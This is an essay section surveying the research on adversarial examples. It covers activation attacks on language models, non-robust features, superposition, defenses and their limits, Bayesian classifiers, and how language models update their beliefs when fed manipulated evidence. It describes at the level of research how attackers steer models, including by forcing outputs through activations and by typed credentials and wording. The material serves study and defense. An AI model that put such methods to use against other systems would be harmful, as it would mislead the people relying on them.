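In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) suggested that networks are vulnerable because an attacker controls far more of the input than is needed to determine the output. Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits. An attacker who can only raise or lower each of the image's 150,528 numbers by one step, or leave it unchanged, has about 239,000 bits of choice.

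An image classifier has a fixed number of classes, but a language model's output can be as long as the experimenter likes. Fort therefore attacked language models' activations, the numbers that a model computes from each token (a word or part of a word). The attacker could add anything to the activations of the first few tokens, and it tried to make the model continue with a particular sequence of random tokens. Fort measured the cost as

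attack resistance = (a × d × p) / (t × log₂ V)

The numerator is the number of bits the attacker controls, which come from *a* tokens, each with *d* activations of *p* bits. The denominator is the number of bits the attacker determines in the output, which consists of *t* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*. The value of *t* is the output length at which half the attacks succeed.

Pythia is a family of openly available language models. The smallest has 512 activations of 16 bits each per token, or 8,192 bits. Controlling one token's activations determined 24.2 tokens of output, or about 378 bits. The attack resistance was therefore 21.7, meaning the attacker had to control 21.7 bits of input for each bit of output.

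The five Pythia models had attack resistances from 15.0 to 25.0, and three models from other families had resistances from 26.8 to 49.0. The smallest Pythia model's resistance was 8.3 when the attacker replaced whole tokens. No model's resistance could fall much below 1, because n bits of control cannot determine more than n bits of output.

The ratio varied more than threefold, but Fort called it remarkably constant given that the largest model was almost 100 times the size of the smallest. The ratio probably overstates how many bits an attacker needs to control, because the models may not use all 16 bits of each activation. The experiment also didn't limit the size of the changes, so it does not show what small changes can do. These figures are for small models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

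In later work with Salvatore and Ganguli, Fort measures dimensions instead of bits. For each class, they consider all the images that a network assigns to that class with a probability above 90 percent. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes that threshold. They then estimate the number of directions in which the samples vary substantially.

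The images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class extend in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Because the images it classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, any picture of a dog will be close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions of lower dimension, and reaching those regions took larger changes to an image. The regions still had about 250 dimensions in the most robust networks. For a few classes in these networks, images sampled from the regions looked like recognizable horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

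The sampling method may account for part of this correlation. If a network is easy to fool, random noise needs only a small change to reach the 90 percent region, so the samples keep most of the noise's variation in every direction. A high dimension may therefore partly be another sign that the network is easy to fool, not the reason for it.

### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks are fooled because they learn real patterns that people ignore. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the correct label, and non-robust if a small change to the image can make it indicate a different label. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy is likely to use that texture, so an attacker can add it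 to a picture of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

Their main evidence is an experiment with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a picture of a dog and alter it slightly so that a trained network calls it a cat.
2. Label the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
3. Do the same for a whole dataset, then train a new network on it.
4. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

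The new network classified many of the ordinary pictures correctly. It could not have learned to recognize real cats from pictures that look like dogs if the alterations had been meaningless noise. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this dataset. In one, the researchers chose the new labels at random, so the visible animal did not predict the label. In the other, the visible animal did predict the new label (every dog was labeled a cat, for instance), yet the network still learned the faint features.

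More recent work supports the existence of these features but limits how much they explain. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images, where such features look like noise when isolated. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights rather than these features. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds that non-robust features can also mislead a network on unaltered images, including some that adversarially trained networks classify correctly. It also cites 2023 research suggesting that these features are useful mainly to networks trained on labeled data.

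### Features that share neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and when there are more features than dimensions, these directions cannot all be at right angles. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This usually does little harm because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them together. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds

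100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

to the activation of "cat", as much as a full unit of the real feature.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Gorton and Lewis varied how often the features appeared, which changes how much superposition a network uses. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition.

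Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. In the last layer examined, projected gradient attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images did. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it caused the vulnerability there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also distinguishes between evidence from models with known features and indirect measurements in trained networks.

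In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a more controlled toy task, where they could work out the best attack from the overlaps between features. Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match). When a network had enough dimensions to keep its classes separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

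Superposition may also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on strongly correlated features arranged those features in almost the same way, and 98 percent of attacks on one network worked on another. With uncorrelated features, the arrangements differed and only 5 percent of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that changed the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", and the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not necessary, and that it probably matters most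 in networks short of capacity.

The explanations are compatible. A non-robust feature could be brittle because it overlaps with others, and high dimensions give an attacker more small changes to combine. Salvatore and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

### Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

The main defense is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the correct label anyway. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

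average over images of [the largest J(θ, x + δ, y) with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε]

Each round of training first searches for the most damaging change δ to each image, usually with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. The search makes training much slower.

Goodfellow and colleagues added images altered by their one-step attack to a digit classifier's training. This reduced its error rate on attacked images from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent and slightly reduced errors on ordinary ones. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86 to 90 percent, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. However, when the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent. The most robust networks now also train on large numbers of images generated by diffusion models.

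Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a stronger attack will fail. Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the winning label, no attacker can change the answer by moving the image less than

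σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in total distance. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee works because a small move leaves the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlapping with those of the original, so the vote cannot change much.

With a σ of 0.5 and 90 percent of the vote, the guaranteed distance is 0.64, where each color value runs from 0 to 1. This is small for an image with 150,528 color values, because a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by less than half a brightness step. Changing every value by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, moves the image more than nine times the guaranteed distance. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the images harder to classify. In practice, the defender estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

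### How robust the best classifiers are

Researchers compare defenses on *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard. It uses AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench restricts defenses that use randomness or run an optimization for each image, because these often just make the gradient harder to follow.

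Salvatore and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed images by up to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly but none of the attacked ones. One of the most robust networks in their comparison classified about 93 percent of unaltered images correctly and 71.07 percent of attacked ones. The best entry on the leaderboard, by Bartoldson and colleagues, reaches about 74 percent under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models on the leaderboard for this test, none newer than 2024.

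ImageNet is harder, even with the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a range of robust networks on 1,000 photographs. Eleven of the networks classified between 38.8 and 53.6 percent correctly under attack, compared with 70 to 79 percent without an attack. A larger network that Liu and colleagues released in 2023 reaches nearly 60 percent on the leaderboard.

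All these scores are upper limits, because an untried attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. They also apply only to the maximum change allowed in the test, so a network that resists changes of 4/255 may still fail at 8/255.

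## How controlled evidence differs from an adversarial example

A sender that controls evidence and an attacker with an adversarial example can both lead a receiver to the wrong conclusion by changing what it sees, but they exploit different weaknesses. These weaknesses are easiest to tell apart in a classifier simple enough to analyze exactly.

### An example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose images come from two equally common classes, A and B, and each image has 10,000 pixels. The average value of every pixel is +0.05 in class A and −0.05 in class B, and each pixel also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One pixel reveals almost nothing, but together they identify the class almost perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of A in nats are

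2 × Σ wᵢ × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i and its weight wᵢ is 0.05. Images from class A score +50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so this ideal classifier makes about one mistake in 3.5 million images.

An attacker now lowers every pixel of an image from class A by 0.1. A typical score falls from +50 to −50, and the classifier answers B. This change turns the distribution of class A into exactly the distribution of class B, so no test of the image could distinguish the result from a genuine B. The classifier's answer follows correctly from the pixels under the assumption that nobody altered them. Only that assumption is wrong, much like Alice's assumption that her friend had thrown the die only once.

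Next, suppose half of the classifier's weights, chosen at random, are too high by 0.1 and the rest are too low by 0.1, so they are 0.15 and −0.05 instead of 0.05. Errors of this size are realistic, because a classifier that estimated its weights from 50 images of each class would make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On ordinary images the errors mostly cancel out. Class A still scores +50 on average, and although the standard deviation rises to 22, the classifier is right 98.7 percent of the time.

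This time the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.05, down if its weight is too high and up otherwise. (The fast gradient sign method would find the same attack.) The flawed classifier's typical score falls from +50 to −50 nats. The rises and falls cancel out in the ideal classifier's score, which doesn't change, so the image contains as much evidence for A as before.

For any change δᵢ to the pixels, if eᵢ is the error in each weight, the score changes by

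2 × Σ 0.05 × δᵢ + 2 × Σ eᵢ × δᵢ

The sum containing 0.05 is the change in the real evidence, and the sum containing eᵢ comes entirely from the classifier's errors. An attack can work through either sum or both.

Exploiting errors takes a smaller change. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) gives the ideal classifier's error rate when an attacker can move every image by a total distance r:

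Φ((2r − D) / 2σ)

D is the distance between the class averages (10 here), σ is the noise, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a bell-curve probability. When r is 2.5, the ideal classifier misreads 0.6 percent of images, while the best attack of that size makes the flawed classifier misread 60 percent.

An attacker may also want to remove all evidence about the label. In *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020) look for the changes that most reduce the mutual information between a signal and its label. In the pixel example, lowering every pixel of an A by 0.05 and raising every pixel of a B by 0.05 makes the classes identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Yi and colleagues show that such attacks are much harder when the receiver has several copies of the signal.

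### The main differences

| | Controlled evidence | Adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The evidence itself, or what the receiver knows about its origin | The input, but not the correct answer |
| What is at fault | Usually the receiver's picture of the source; sometimes nothing | The receiver's calculation |
| What limits the attacker | Plausibility | Distance from the original input |
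| Do the probability bounds apply? | Yes, in terms of the receiver's own probabilities | No |
| Does the effect last? | Yes, because the posterior becomes the next prior | Usually only for that input |
| What helps | Modeling the sender, independent sources, original records | Better weights, adversarial training, smoothing |

Sometimes nothing is at fault, as with Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who understands the prosecutor's test perfectly.

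The probability bounds hold only if the likelihoods are correct, or at least consistent. An unaltered image from class A should have a chance of at most e^−10, or 1 in 22,000, of giving 10 nats of evidence for B. The same bound limits a sender who chooses when to stop. Even without an attacker, the flawed classifier exceeds this bound, finding that much evidence for B in about 1 in 270 images of class A. A network that outputs only class probabilities also doesn't give the probability of the image itself, P(m), so the cap on how far a single message can raise a belief cannot be calculated.

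Turing showed that when evidence is made of many small pieces, the variance of the total should be twice its mean. The ideal classifier meets this condition, with a mean of 50 and a variance of 100. The flawed classifier has the same mean but a variance of 500, which is another sign of its fault. Dividing its scores by five would correct the ratio and make its confidence match its accuracy on ordinary images, but it wouldn't stop the attack, which would then move a typical score from +10 to −10. Accounting for uncertainty about the weights also makes the classifier less confident without changing which class it favors.

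An adversarial example can have lasting effects if the receiver stores the result. If a classifier adds up the scores from several photographs of the same object, an attacked photograph scoring −50 cancels a clean one scoring +50. Tampering with training data changes the classifier itself, which changes every later answer.

Supplying a false model is not clearly either controlled evidence or an adversarial example. The receiver ends up with wrong likelihoods, much as a flawed classifier has wrong weights, but the sender created the errors instead of finding them.

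### Small changes that fool an ideal classifier

The size of a change is not always enough to tell the two kinds of attack apart, because small changes can fool even an ideal classifier for some classes. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, prove that the ideal classifier's resistance depends on the classes. When both classes have the same noise in every direction and their averages are far apart relative to that noise, the ideal classifier resists almost every change smaller than half the distance between the averages. This holds for any number of pixels, so high dimensions alone do not make a classifier vulnerable.

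But the classes may not be so symmetrical. Suppose one corner pixel is very close to zero in class A, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but varies with a standard deviation of 1 in class B. Changing it by 0.02 shifts the log-odds by 200 nats towards B, far more than the rest of the image can offset. Nobody would notice the change, and the picture still shows the same thing.

This meets the usual definition of an adversarial example, but the classifier's calculation is correct, because an unaltered image from class A would practically never have that value. The mistake, as with a forged watermark, is assuming that nobody has altered the image. A receiver can protect itself by allowing for slight degradation in every pixel.

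To find out which explanation applies to real networks, Richardson and Weiss generated 15 sets of realistic face and digit images from known formulas, which let them calculate the ideal classifier. The average change needed to fool the ideal classifier for telling male faces from female ones was 0.9 when they built in an asymmetry and 3.3 when they didn't. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible.

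They then trained convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, on the symmetrical sets. All 15 were accurate but easy to fool. For recognizing smiles, the average change needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the ideal classifier. Training on up to a million images didn't help. Fooling a support vector machine, an older method that compares each image with stored examples, took a change of 2.23 when it was trained on the same data. The images allowed a robust answer, so in these cases the fault lay in what the networks had learned.

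A classifier can be correct on every image that occurs and still be vulnerable to attack. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that an ideal classifier has no adversarial examples if real data cover the whole space of inputs, but can have them if the data leave gaps. For example, if every training photograph has a black border, the weights on the border pixels never affect the output during training, so training doesn't correct them, and an attacker can change the output by brightening the border. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves a similar result for a simple model, showing that ordinary training from a random start can settle on a classifier that is as accurate as possible but very easy to attack.

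### False inputs to Bayesian predictors

The attacks on Bayesian inference described so far mostly changed the data the receiver learned from. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) study attacks that leave those data unchanged and falsify the case the receiver is asked to predict. As with poisoned datasets, the attacker can aim for a particular average or a whole target distribution, and finds the changes by following a gradient.

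One attack was on a linear model that predicts house prices in California districts from eight facts about each district. The attacker wanted every prediction to be twice the average price. Changes of up to 0.2 in total distance reduced the typical gap between the prediction and this target from 2.27 to 0.36, and changes of up to 0.5 reduced it to 0.025.

The attack uses false evidence if a district that really had the altered figures would be worth the predicted price, because the model is then right and the attacker has only lied about the district. If such a district would not be worth that price, the attack exploits an error in the model and is an adversarial example. Either is possible for the houses, because some districts really are worth twice the average.

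The answer is clearer for a model that predicts the quality of white wine from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker's target was about 11.8, twice the average score of about 5.9. With changes of up to 0.5, the typical gap to the target was 1.4, so the model was predicting scores of about 10, higher than any wine in the data received. The attack moved the wines along a straight line that real wines don't follow.

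Arce and colleagues also imagine a winery that reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency that uses a small Bayesian neural network. A change of 0.7 raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeds 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. The winery is lying, like an attacker who edits a dataset, but such a small lie probably has such a large effect partly because of errors in the network.

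The winery wouldn't need to know the agency's network. In tests where the winery aimed for a particular market value, an attack designed on a different network worked almost as well as one designed on the agency's own. Attackers who knew only the seven most useful measurements did much better than those who knew only the seven least useful.

Attacks can also target the receiver's uncertainty. A Bayesian network trained on handwritten digits was normally much less certain about letters, which were not in its training data, so high uncertainty could serve as a warning. Changes of 0.5 almost eliminated this difference in certainty. Making the network uncertain about real digits was easier than making it confident about letters.

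### Bayesian neural networks under attack

A Bayesian neural network uses the training data to assign probabilities to many possible settings of its weights, then averages the predictions from those settings. Because these probabilities represent uncertainty about the weights, researchers hoped the network would resist attacks or at least make them detectable.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found no such protection. They trained small Bayesian neural networks on handwritten digits using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they call the gold standard for sampling the weights. Accuracy fell from 99.26 percent on ordinary digits to 0.57 percent when projected gradient descent was used to change pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. An ordinary network of the same design fell from 99.34 to 1.10 percent. The Bayesian networks' uncertainty didn't reliably identify the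 attacked images either.

Earlier papers had reported that a Bayesian network of this kind was still 97 percent accurate under attack. Feng and colleagues examined the code and found mistakes that had weakened the attacks. For example, the code converted scores into probabilities twice, and numerical overflow set many of the gradients that the attack follows to zero. With the mistakes corrected, accuracy under attack was 2.19 percent. They don't dispute the theory behind the earlier claims, which concerns networks with unlimited data.

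The pixel example suggests why averaging can fail. If 100 classifiers had independent errors of 0.1 in every weight, averaging their scores would reduce the errors to about 0.01, and a shift of 0.05 per pixel along the remaining errors would move the score by only 8 nats. If all 100 had the same errors, averaging wouldn't reduce them at all. Attacks often transfer from one network to another, so real networks seem to share many of their errors. Bayes' rule can give more weight to the better networks in a set, but it can't correct an error they all share.

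### Gal and Smith's conditions for immunity

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that a classifier has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions:

- It treats images as equivalent whenever the real data do. For example, if moving a cat to the left never changes the right answer, it never changes the classifier's answer.
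- Its uncertainty rises quickly enough as an input moves away from the training images and their equivalents.

An input counts as adversarial here only if the classifier is confident about it. The proof also assumes that the classifier is certain and correct about every training image. Because the classifier's output changes continuously, it remains confident and correct in a small region around each of these images. Outside these regions, the uncertainty condition makes it unsure, so it is never confidently wrong.

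Without the condition about equivalent images, the result would be trivial, because a classifier could qualify by recognizing only its exact training images and rejecting everything else. If the data are two spheres, one inside the other, a classifier that ignores rotation needs only one example from each sphere to classify every point on both.

Gal and Smith acknowledge that they haven't proved that any real network meets their theorem's conditions. In their own experiment on artificial digits, an attack with changes of up to 0.1 altered a Bayesian network's answers on 14 percent of images, compared with 10 percent for random noise. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52 and 3 percent. Feng and colleagues' much worse results are consistent with the theorem, but suggest that Bayesian networks trained on real digits fail to meet its conditions. Feng and colleagues also used larger changes,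 and probably made the attack stronger by averaging ten sampled networks at each step where Gal and Smith used one.

A classifier that met both conditions could still receive false evidence. For example, an attacker who wants it to report a cat can show it a real photograph of a cat.

### Classifiers that model how images arise

Unlike the networks discussed so far, a generative classifier estimates how probable the image would be in each class, then applies Bayes' rule. This makes it more like the Bayesian receivers in earlier sections. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) built one from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Their classifier first adjusts the image slightly to make it more probable under the model. It then adds noise and has the model predict that noise, assuming first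 that the image shows a cat, then a dog, and so on. It chooses the class with the smallest prediction error.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the diffusion classifier got 75.67 percent of attacked images right, and the best adversarially trained network in the comparison got 70.90 percent. The diffusion classifier had never trained on attacks, and its advantage was larger against kinds of attack that the other network hadn't trained on.

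Chen and colleagues also prove that an optimal diffusion model would be completely robust to the usual attacks. Their optimal model has the lowest possible error on both the training and test images, and it classifies a picture by how close it is to those images. The theorem therefore applies to a model that already fits the images it will be tested on, and is weak evidence of how a real model would handle new ones.

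Other results are less impressive. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) adds a small classifier to the internal features of an existing diffusion model. The resulting classifiers resist attacks meaningfully, but less well than the best adversarially trained networks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) finds that generative classifiers cope better when conditions differ from those in training, but calls the computation needed to run them "currently impractically high". According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), competitive models on the RobustBench leaderboard still rely on adversarial training.

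Modeling the images helps only if the model is accurate. In the pixel example, a generative classifier would estimate the average image of each class and derive its weights from the difference between those averages. With 50 images per class, it would make the same errors of about 0.1 that the attacker exploited. With 5,000 per class, the errors would shrink to about 0.01.

### Modeling the attacker

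*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) applies the idea of a strategic receiver to adversarial examples. The receiver models the attacker as a random process that turns a clean image into the one it receives. It then infers which clean images could have produced the received image and averages its answers over them.

They tested several versions on handwritten digits, using projected gradient descent with a total distance of up to 2.

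| Defense | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Training against a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Working backwards to the clean image | 89% | 81% |

The table understates how well conventional adversarial training can perform, because the version tested used only one-step attacks. Working backwards also requires the receiver to keep its whole training set and compare every new image with it. Results for defenses that clean up an image can also be misleading. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a stronger attack reduced the accuracy of one such defense, based on a diffusion model, from 71.29 to 44.53 percent.

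Modeling the attacker could fix the flawed classifier in the pixel example. If it learned that attackers shift pixels in the pattern of its errors, it could ignore that pattern. Removing the pattern from its weights would leave exactly 0.05 for every pixel, which makes the classifier ideal. But if the attacker turns every A into a typical B and leaves the real Bs alone, the class can't be recovered from the image. A receiver that models this attack will be appropriately unsure, with a belief of 50 percent, and will need another source of evidence to identify the class.

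### Images that sway people

Several experiments have tested whether people are really immune to adversarial examples.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. In one experiment, an attack had altered one version so that networks would misclassify it, for example as a cat. The other version had the mirror image of that alteration, which has little effect on networks. When asked which version looked more like a cat, people chose the one that fooled networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Some influence appeared even when no color value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255.

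This is a small bias in answers to an unusual question, and it doesn't mean that people mistook the picture for a cat. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* casts doubt on earlier claims that people can guess how networks will label adversarial images. Agreement between people and networks fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. People had partly been guessing from superficial features such as color.

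Larger changes can have much stronger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design the changes. They showed people each image for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. About 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original animal. When they aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people.

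The allowed distance was 30, or about 20 brightness steps out of 255 per color value if spread evenly. This is roughly five times the usual limit for ImageNet. If most viewers now see a dog, it is hard to argue that "frog" is still correct. The change is similar to lowering every pixel by 0.1 in the pixel example, which puts the image in the other class.

Smaller changes can cause the same problem. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks within 8/255 that also changed what people saw. In one case, most observers took a house for a road. Benchmarks would count this as a successful attack, although the network gave the same answer as those observers. A limit on distance is therefore only a rough way to ensure that the correct answer stays the same.

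Resisting small changes doesn't make a network classify images as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of robust networks classified differently. The two networks in a pair always gave opposite answers, so exactly one agreed with whatever a person chose, and their average agreement had to be about 50 percent. Four networks matched the choices of 60 people 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, so none did clearly better than the others. The more informative comparison used 17 other robust networks that weren't involved in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time.

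### A false argument as an adversarial example for a mind

A persuasive false argument can be seen as an adversarial example for a mind. People learn to judge arguments from limited experience, so their judgment presumably has errors, and a persuader can search for words that exploit those errors. Suppose a patient accepts an operation if the surgeon says that 90 percent of patients survive, but refuses it if the surgeon says that 10 percent die. The facts are the same, so if the wording conveys no other information, the different decision comes from an error in the patient's reasoning.

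Research on vision gives this view some support. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if its inputs have many dimensions and it makes some mistakes on ordinary noisy inputs. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that each person's vision may have its own weaknesses, which experiments would be unlikely to reveal because nobody can search an individual brain as an attacker searches a network. The human experiments above used images designed to fool networks, so they may underestimate the effect of an attack aimed at one person.

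The main objection is that many false arguments would also persuade a flawless reasoner. Someone who sees 50 heads, and has good reason to believe, wrongly, that these were all the tosses, should conclude that the coin is biased. They calculate correctly from a false belief about the source.

Arguments also don't fit easily into the definition of an adversarial example. There is no agreed way to measure the distance between two arguments, and a new argument usually adds claims, which count as evidence if the listener trusts the speaker. A persuader can't compute a gradient for a person, and a person remembers earlier attempts, whereas an attacker can try thousands of images on a copy of a network without changing it. A person who accepts an argument may also use its conclusion in later decisions, while classifying one image doesn't affect how a network with fixed weights classifies the next.

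The disagreement is partly about which arguments to consider, and the shift in belief from each one can be divided as in the pixel example. The effect of controlled evidence is the shift a flawless reasoner would have made, given the same information and the same trust in the speaker. The rest comes from the listener's errors. Lessons in logic may reduce those errors, but they won't protect a juror from a prosecutor who leaves out the alibi. One can calculate both parts for coins and pixels. For a real political argument, nobody knows exactly how far a flawless reasoner would have moved, so the division is usually a matter of judgment.

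## Language models as receivers of controlled evidence

A language model receives everything as text. Suppose a message reads "A senior inspector confirms that the die is loaded, as thirteen fives clearly prove." The model gets a report about the throws, a claim about who is speaking and some emphatic wording, all in one sentence. If the message shifts the model's belief, there are three possible causes, which can also combine:

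- False evidence. The model updates reasonably on facts that someone invented or selected, as Alice did.
- Misplaced trust. The model gives too much weight to signs of credibility, such as a job title or a citation, that anyone could have typed.
- Wording. The model responds to tone, vagueness or layout that has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

A language model misled by false evidence may still be reasoning correctly from that evidence. If its answer changes because of wording alone, it is making an error much like those that adversarial images exploit. Misplaced trust is harder to classify, because some trust in a stated source is usually reasonable.

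### Reading a model's belief

By a model's belief, researchers usually mean a probability they can measure, without assuming that the model has anything like a human conviction. The simplest way to get this probability is to ask the model for it. This works with any model, but the answer is just more text, and training may make the model sound more or less sure than its other behavior suggests.

If the developer gives access to token probabilities, a researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two answers. If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10 nats. A message that swaps the two probabilities shifts the belief by 2.20 nats, or 3.2 bits. This method detects shifts too small to change the answer, but the model's habits of phrasing also affect the measurement.

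Behavior is a third source of evidence. The researcher gives the model a choice that should depend on the belief, such as whether to diagnose a patient. But choices also depend on preferences. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's, so an unexpected choice may reflect the model's preferences rather than its beliefs.

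Other methods look for beliefs that a single answer can hide. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) uses probes, simple regressions that estimate the prior, the update and the posterior from a model's internal activations, because wrong beliefs can lead to the right choices. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model secretly picks an item, and describes how its internal belief can drift to another item while its answers remain consistent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) checks whether the model also answers questions about neighboring facts correctly.

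In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities that language models state explain their decisions. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients, 200 for each of four medical tasks. In one chat the model estimated the probability of a condition, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the stated probability contained everything the model had inferred, also knowing the model's decision would not improve predictions of who had the condition.

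In all 16 combinations of task and model setting, the decision contained information that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the prediction most for Llama 4 Scout, by 15 percent on average. The reduction was about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, so a strong model's stated probability is informative but still leaves out some of the information in its decision.

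A model's answers can also contradict each other. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events. A model that gives 60 percent to an event and 50 percent to its negation is incoherent, because someone could sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 when the two together pay exactly 1. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, most sets of answers contained such a contradiction. When they asked the questions in a single chat, only 10 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sets and one in 30 of Gemma 4 31B's contained one. Measuring a belief before and after persuasion in separate chats can therefore add inconsistencies that persuasion didn't cause.

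### How closely updates follow Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to compare each model's belief updates with its own likelihoods. For example, a speaker who says they like "social observers" is probably more likely to name Jane Austen than William Shakespeare as a favorite author. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to that remark given each author, which gives the weight of evidence in nats. They then measured how far the remark moved the model's log-odds between the two authors.

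Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual updates ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model tested. Larger models generally did better. Every model underreacted, updating by only about 0.3 to 0.5 nats for each nat of evidence. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also lower this ratio, so the true underreaction may be smaller. All of these were base models with at most 15 billion parameters, not yet trained to act as assistants.

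*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier controlled tests also found violations of the martingale property, under which a receiver's expected posterior equals its prior. If a model violates this property, its beliefs can drift in a predictable direction as it reads more, even if nobody is trying to persuade it.

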